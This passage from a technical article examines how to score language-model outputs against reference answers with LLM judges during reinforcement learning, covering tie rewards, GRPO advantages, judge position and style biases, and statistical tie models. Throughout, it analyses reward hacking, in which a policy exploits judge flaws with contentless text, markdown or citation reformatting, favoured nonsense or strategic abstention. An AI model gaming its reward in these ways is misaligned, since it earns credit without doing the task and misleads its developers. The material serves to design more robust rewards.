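Most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples, and the contentless ones then removed most of the remaining weakness. Adding the contentless examples hardly changed the judge's accuracy on normal answers, which fell from 95.0% to 94.5% on VerifyBench and rose slightly on the hard set. Zhao and colleagues don't report training a policy against the repaired judge, so it isn't clear how well the judge would hold up if training led the policy to exploit new flaws. A developer also can't use this method on a commercial judge that doesn't allow fine-tuning.

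For math problems, a developer can also leave the question out of the judge's prompt at no extra expense. Zhao and colleagues advise caution about doing this for other tasks, because a judge often needs the question to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

An audit before training can show whether any of this is necessary. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 outputs, about 5% as many as a training run, to measure how often the policy produces each pattern. The audit also helped them choose judges. They skipped one newer judge because it accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 1.5% of problems, too few for exploitation to be likely. But an audit covers only the patterns on its list, and it describes the policy before training, so it can miss patterns that become common later.

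| Defence | Main gap | Effect on correct short answers | Effect on justified abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule requiring a final answer | Contentless text in the right format | Accepts them if the format is right | Rejects it unless the format allows for it |
| Length limit | Contentless text of normal length | Penalizes them if they are below the minimum | Usually penalizes it |
| Contentless examples for the judge | Outputs unlike the examples | Probably small, but not tested separately | The judge may treat it as contentless |
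| Audit before training | Unlisted patterns and later changes | None | None |

Abstention is the hardest case, because "I don't know" looks much like avoiding the task. A developer could give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and partial credit for abstaining. The policy then earns more by abstaining whenever its chance of being right is below that partial credit. On Lyu and colleagues' hard problems, the original policy was right 16.6% of the time, so with any credit above about 0.17 it would earn more by abstaining on every problem than by trying them all, and it could give up on the problems it was supposed to learn from.

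Giving the credit only on questions that the reference marks as unanswerable would avoid this. But if a question has an answer and the policy can't produce it, responding "I don't know" would still earn no more than a wrong guess.

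## How to score an output that matches the reference

An agreement reward, by definition, gives the maximum score to an output that says just what the reference says. With a win or indistinguishability reward, the developer has to choose what score a match gets, and the choice affects whether the policy learns to stay close to the reference or depart from it.

### Identical, equivalent and equally good

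The forum regular's reply about the basil was "too much water. let it dry out and check the pot drains". An output that repeats those words is identical to it. Reply A, which gives the same diagnosis and advice in other words, is equivalent. An output that helps the gardener just as much with different advice, such as how to repot the plant in dry soil, is equally good but not a match. Many win rewards score matches and equally good outputs alike, as ties.

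Ordinary software can check whether an output is identical to the reference. OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide to scoring outputs for evaluation and fine-tuning, describes a case-sensitive string check that returns 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. Checking whether two different texts are equivalent usually requires a judge, as on VerifyBench.

Equal quality is much harder to detect, because how often a judge reports a tie depends on whether it scores outputs separately or compares them directly. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored responses one at a time from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so about two-thirds of pairs tied. When it compared 7,000 pairs directly and could answer "tie", it did so for only 3.9%. Many of the pairs with tied scores did differ in quality. On those pairs, the direct comparison nearly always picked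 a winner, and it was right 78.5% of the time. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) found the same pattern in a judge of simulated landings. Half of the pairs tied when the judge scored the landings separately, but only 2.7% tied when it ranked them.

A judge can also give two texts different scores separately but call them a tie when it sees them together. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) show DeepSeek-V3 doing this with two rewrites of a sentence, which it had scored 8 and 6. They trained a judge to avoid such contradictions by rewarding a "tie" verdict only if the two texts had equal scores in the training data. Its separate and paired verdicts agreed 65.5% of the time, compared with 60.6% for the model it started from.

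A tie verdict is therefore weak evidence that an output matches the reference. A developer who wants to give matches a specific reward would do better to check for them first, by comparing the strings and then asking the judge whether the two texts are equivalent. The judge can then compare the remaining outputs with the reference for quality.

### Full, half, nothing or a capped amount

| Payment for a match | Best argument | Reference it suits | Main danger |
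|---|---|---|---|
| Full | No output can be more correct | The only correct answer | Correcting a flawed reference earns nothing extra |
| Half | A match is neither better nor worse than the reference | One good answer among many, or a baseline | Superficial changes can turn a tie into a win |
| None | Repeating a baseline adds nothing | A baseline the policy can easily copy | A match earns no more than a bad output |
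| Set by a cap | An imitation shouldn't seem more genuine than the original | A sample of how somebody writes | The incentive depends on exactly where the cap is |

If the reference is the only correct answer, an equivalent output should get the same reward as an identical one. But in an example in OpenAI's guide, the judge gives 1 for an exact match, 0.5 if the answers are "somewhat similar in meaning", and 0 otherwise. Suppose one output repeats the reference and three others paraphrase it correctly. If the judge applies "exact" literally, the rewards are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and GRPO pushes the policy away from all three correct paraphrases.

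Half credit could also go to a wrong answer that resembles the right one. The guide's sample code tests the grader with a reference of 1.0 and an answer of 0.9, which is close but not the same. The prompt is only an illustration, and OpenAI is deprecating graders, so it isn't evidence that this scoring works well. A more careful example on the page allows small misspellings in a person's name but requires the email address to match exactly, then averages the two scores. A developer could similarly be strict about a reference's facts and lenient about its wording.

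If the reference is one good answer among many, an output that matches it should get no more reward than an equally good alternative. Giving both half the maximum reward treats them equally and leaves room to reward better outputs. Giving the full reward to anything at least as good as the reference also treats them equally, but then the policy gets no extra reward for surpassing the reference.

If the reference is a baseline, an output that matches it could score zero, because the developer already has the baseline and a policy that reproduces it has added nothing. But a competent copy would then score the same as nonsense. Half credit avoids that problem and is common in practice. *MatrixReward*, for example, gives each text half a point for a tie, and *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) follows the same convention when it measures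 a judge's accuracy.

The table below shows the GRPO advantages for a group with one win, two matches and one loss.

| Payment for a match | Win | Each match | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 0.5 | +1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |
| 1 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

With no credit, training discourages matching as strongly as losing. With full credit, it encourages matching as strongly as winning.

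### When it pays to depart from the reference

The reward for a match, t, also determines which risks are worth taking. The rule below is an original calculation, not a published result. It assumes that the policy can reliably produce a match, that a win earns a reward of 1, and that a loss earns 0.

Suppose the policy writes something different instead. The judge calls it a win with probability w and a loss with probability l, and otherwise calls a tie, which also pays t. Departing from the reference earns more on average if

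w + (1 − w − l) × t > t

Subtracting t from both sides and rearranging gives

w / (w + l) > t

So the policy gains by departing only if the share of wins among the decided comparisons is greater than t.

- With t = 0, any chance of a win is enough. An output that wins 5% of the time and loses 95% of the time earns 0.05, while a match earns nothing.
- With t = 0.5, departing pays if a win is more likely than a loss.
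- With t = 1, departing never pays, because the share of wins can't exceed 1. At best, an output that never loses earns the same as a match.

For example, an output that differs from the reference might win 30% of the time, lose 20% and tie 50%, which means it wins 60% of the comparisons that aren't ties. With t = 0.5, it scores 0.55 on average, more than the 0.5 for matching the reference. With t = 0.75, it averages 0.675, less than the 0.75 for matching.

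The wins in this formula are the judge's verdicts, including its mistakes. Suppose the judge prefers a certain kind of nonsense to the reference 5% of the time. If matches score zero, the nonsense earns a higher average reward than a correct copy. If matches score one half, the nonsense earns more only if it wins more often than it loses. A higher score for matches therefore gives some protection against reward hacking, but it also discourages real improvements that the judge doesn't reliably recognize.

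It is reasonable to assume that the policy can match the reference when the problem is easy arithmetic or the reference is in the policy's own prompt, but unrealistic when the reference is a forum comment the policy has never seen. In that case the policy can't rely on matching the reference, although t still affects the reward it gets for outputs that the judge considers as good as the reference.

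### How GRPO changes the threshold

The rule applies exactly to average rewards and to versions of GRPO that only subtract the group mean, but not to versions that also divide by the standard deviation. Suppose three outputs in a group match the reference and one departs from it. If t is strictly between 0 and 1, the departing output's advantage is +1.73 if it wins and −1.73 if it loses. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference in rewards, so departing has a positive average advantage if a win is more likely than a loss, whether a match scores 0.1 or 0.9.

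The two extremes behave as before. With t = 0, a loss leaves all four rewards equal, so departing from the reference carries no risk. With t = 1, a win leaves them all equal, so departing brings no gain.

A group of only matches provides no training signal, whatever t is. This is harmless when the reference is the only correct answer, because the policy has nothing left to learn from that prompt. But when the reference is a baseline, a policy that always reproduces it gets no signal to improve. The policy has to produce something different before the judge can reward it for doing better. Discarding the group, as *DAPO* does, wouldn't help.

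If 15 of the 16 outputs in a group match the reference, the remaining one gets an advantage of +3.87 or −3.87, depending on the judge's verdict. A single false positive could therefore move the policy substantially away from a good reference.

### Where to put a cap

In Turing-RL, the judge should give an exact copy of the person's reply a rating of 4 ("cannot tell"), which pays 0.5. The cap limits the reward for any output to 0.667. If a failed departure gets the lowest rating and earns nothing, the average reward for departing exceeds 0.5 only if

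chance of reaching the cap × 0.667 > 0.5

which requires a chance above 75%. Without the cap, a rating of 7 would pay 1, and an output that aimed for it would need only a 50% chance of success. The cap therefore makes caricature a worse bet, in addition to limiting its reward.

The threshold falls if a failure loses less reward. An output that just misses and gets a 3 still earns 0.333, so the required chance of success is (0.5 − 0.333) / (0.667 − 0.333) = 50%. Wang and colleagues divide by the standard deviation in groups of four, which lowers the 75% threshold to 50% if one output departs and three match. Working through the possible verdicts gives about 58% if two depart and 60% if three do.

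Capping the rating at 4 would remove the incentive, because no output could then earn more than a match. That fits the aim of being indistinguishable from the person, though the policy would still have to produce something as convincing as a real reply. Either cap also lowers the average reward if the ratings are noisy, because it reduces the high ratings and leaves the low ones alone. If an exact copy gets a 2 half the time and a 6 the other half, its average rating is still 4, but its average reward is (0.167 + 0.667) / 2 = 0.417.

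A cap can also be useful when the judge sees no reference text. In *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal*, the judge, DeepSeek, attributed only 34.7% of its own CommonsenseQA answers to itself. It should attribute a perfect imitator's answers to itself at about the same rate, but the reward keeps rising above that rate. The trained policy had reached only 22.3%, so this wasn't yet a problem. A developer could set the cap near the rate at which the judge attributes its own outputs to itself.

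### Why identical texts should average one half

Suppose the judge sees two identical, unlabelled texts. Let f be its chance of picking the first, s its chance of picking the second, and e its chance of calling a tie. A win pays 1, a tie pays 0.5 and a loss pays 0. The policy's output then earns f + e/2 on average when it appears first and s + e/2 when it appears second. Averaging the two gives

(f + s + e) / 2 = 1/2

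because the three chances add up to 1. This holds however biased the judge is, since the prompt is exactly the same in both orders and the two position effects cancel. With one order, the output shown first earns 1/2 + (f − s)/2, so the reward for a perfect match depends on the judge's position bias.

This makes identical texts a simple test of a judge. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judges 50 pairs of identical responses and measured f − s. The difference never exceeded 0.04, so a match judged in only one order would have scored between 0.48 and 0.52.

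The order of the responses can bias judges much more when the texts differ. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, favoured the first response on average and kept their verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons when the order was swapped. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the second response more than 60% of the time. A judge that passes the identical-text test may therefore still treat a paraphrase unfairly.

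The exact result also requires unlabelled texts. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a judge prompt that introduces response A as a model's answer that "may need improvement" and response B as a high-quality reference. The judge must name A or B as better and can't declare a tie. If the two texts are identical, neither verdict is right, but the labels bias the judge towards B, so a perfect match could count as a loss nearly every time.

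Another way to handle position bias is to declare a tie whenever the two orders give different verdicts, as Soumik does in some tests. If ties earn half credit and the judge simply reverses its choice after the swap, this rule produces the same reward as averaging. Giving ties full credit would be risky, because a judge as inconsistent as those in *PRIMEAPE* could give full reward in about a third of all comparisons by contradicting itself.

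### Turning a match into a win

For a policy that can match the reference, presentation may be easier to improve than content. Soumik also gave the judges pairs with the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple way to add headings, lists and bold text. The style bias in the table is the share of verdicts for the markdown version minus the share for the plain one. The last column is the reward, calculated from this bias, that a markdown copy of a plain reference would get if a tie counted as half a win.

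| Judge | Style bias | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 0.55 |

An unformatted match scores 0.5, so reformatting it in markdown would raise its score with every judge. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, at least 88% of the decided verdicts must have favoured markdown, so a match would have to score at least 0.88 to remove the incentive to reformat. People also preferred markdown, but much less strongly. Two annotators chose it 57% of the time on a sample of 30 pairs, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time on the same pairs.

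Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, found a similar weakness for citations. They added source labels or displays of evidence to 200 answers to HotpotQA questions without changing the substance. GPT-5.5 preferred the version with citations over the original 85.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 47.2% for DeepSeek V4-Flash.

One remedy is to tell the judge to ignore citations and call a tie if the substance is the same. The strictest instructions stopped judges from choosing worse answers because of their citations, but also made them call ties between answers of different quality. Zhao, Wang and Chen tested judges on 100 pairs in which both answers were correct but one omitted or weakened a necessary piece of evidence. Two human annotators agreed that the complete answer was better in 91 pairs, but judges with strict instructions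 often called a tie. If a judge did this in training, the policy would get the same reward for leaving the evidence out as for including it.

Splitting the task worked better, although it doubles the number of calls. In the first call, the judge removes the citations and records the substance of each answer, including any missing support. In the second, it compares the two records. This restored the judge's preference for the complete answers, which it chose between 96.5% and 100% of the time across the reported tests.

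### Statistical models of ties

Statisticians worked on ties long before anyone used language models as judges. The Bradley–Terry model allows only wins and losses, so one of two equal texts must win. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes the early alternatives. Glenn and David added a tie threshold to a related model in 1960. Rao and Kupper did the same for Bradley–Terry in 1967, and Davidson published a different extension in 1970.

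Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, explain the reasoning behind the last two. Rao and Kupper assumed that a judge can't perceive very small differences, so it declares a tie when the difference it perceives is below a threshold. If d is the output's score minus the reference's, then

- probability of a win = σ(d − α)
- probability of a loss = σ(−d − α)

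and the remaining probability goes to a tie. A larger α produces more ties.

Davidson wanted the ratio of wins to losses to stay the same as in the Bradley–Terry model, where it is e^d. He also made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities of winning and losing (the square root of their product). This gives

- probability of a win = e^d / (e^d + 1 + 2ν × e^(d/2))
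- probability of a tie = 2ν × e^(d/2) / (e^d + 1 + 2ν × e^(d/2))

where a larger ν produces more ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues chose α = log 3 and ν = 1, so that equal texts tie half the time in both models. The table shows the resulting probabilities for three score differences.

| Score difference | Rao–Kupper: win / tie / loss | Davidson: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% / 50% / 25% | 25% / 50% / 25% |
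| 2 | 71% / 25% / 4% | 53% / 39% / 7% |
| 4 | 95% / 5% / 1% | 78% / 21% / 1% |

These models can convert t, the reward for a match, into a required improvement over the reference. In Davidson's model, the share of wins among decided comparisons is σ(d), so departing from the reference raises the expected reward if σ(d) > t. With t = 0.5, any improvement is enough. With t = 0.75, the output must score at least 1.10 higher than the reference. Under Rao and Kupper's model with the same setting, the required difference is 0.74. A real judge's scores also reflect its biases, so reformatting might produce part of that difference.

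### Training on ties

Researchers have used ties in preference training, where a model learns from pairs of outputs. One early approach, which *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) attributes to Nakano and colleagues, treats a tie as if half of the judges had chosen each output. Training then pulls the two outputs' scores together.

More recent methods give ties their own probability. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) does this for reward models, and *Reward Lightning* (2026) does it for a reward model that scores videos. *Reward Lightning* reports that an ordinary Bradley–Terry model often gives the two outputs in a tied pair quite different scores, while the tie-aware version keeps their scores close.

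Chen, Yang and colleagues added both classical models to direct preference optimization. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic measure. They paired the best with the worst as a clear preference, and the two with the closest scores as a tie. For summarization, they chose the tied pairs with a model trained by ordinary preference optimization.

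The ordinary method treated one text in each tied pair as the winner, and adding these pairs made performance worse. The versions with an explicit tie outcome could use the same pairs without performing worse. Ties also kept the trained model closer to its starting point. If two outputs are equally good, the ideal update leaves their relative probability unchanged, so each tied pair limits how far training can move the model.

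These experiments show that it is useful to tell a model that two texts are equally good. They don't show how large the reward for matching a reference should be in reinforcement learning. No published experiment appears to keep the policy, judge and references fixed and vary only that reward. The closest may be the pilot of different reward formulas in *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal*, but it had no reference text to match. The choice of one half therefore rests on symmetry and convention, not on evidence that it trains better policies.

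### When the policy can see the reference

Giving full credit for a match works badly if the reference is in the policy's prompt, because the policy can earn the maximum reward by copying and may not learn to do the task without a reference. Giving copies no reward removes the incentive to copy, but by the rule above, it also makes any change with some chance of winning worthwhile.

Hiding the reference is safer, though it can still leak in less obvious ways. Wang and colleagues kept each target reply out of the person's history. They also had a model write reasoning for the imitation stage, checked whether it gave away the wording of the real reply, and regenerated it if it did. In *Bootstrapping Exploration*, the judge sees the reference before critiquing the policy's output, but is told not to mention, copy or paraphrase the reference. Earlier training can also reveal the answers. Shi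 and colleagues' models had already learned to imitate the references, so they may have been able to reproduce some from memory.

### When the reference is empty or wrong

An empty output exactly matches an empty reference. Sometimes the empty reference is correct, for instance when a monitoring system should report nothing. More often, it is probably a data error, and giving full credit for the match then trains the policy to produce empty outputs.

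How an empty reference affects the score depends on the check. A test for equality gives 1 to an empty output and 0 to every real attempt, which is the worst outcome. A test for whether the output contains the reference usually gives 1 to everything, because most programming languages treat an empty string as part of every string. Under GRPO, that only wastes the prompt, since the model learns nothing when every output gets the same score. An empty reference would also break Turing-RL's length penalty, which divides by the length of the real reply. A developer can avoid these problems by removing empty references before training, or by replacing them with an explicit phrase such as "nothing to report" where silence is the right answer.

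A wrong reference is harder to find. With full credit for matches, a correct output can never earn more than one that repeats the reference's mistake. With half credit, the correct output earns more if the judge prefers it to the reference more than half the time. If the judge prefers the correct output 70% of the time and the reference otherwise, then by the threshold rule, correcting the mistake earns a higher reward with t = 0.5 but not with t = 0.75.

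The judge may pick a winner even when the output and the reference are both wrong. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of judging in Indian languages, looked at pairs in which people had found made-up content in both responses. The AI judge picked a winner in 87% of these pairs, while people did so in 53%. Many of the judge's verdicts must have depended on something other than accuracy, which a policy could learn to exploit.

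If the judge could answer "both bad", the developer could give no reward for matching a poor reference and still give half credit for matching a good one. In the data Yang and colleagues started with, 10.8% of comparisons had such a label, but they removed those examples before training their judge.
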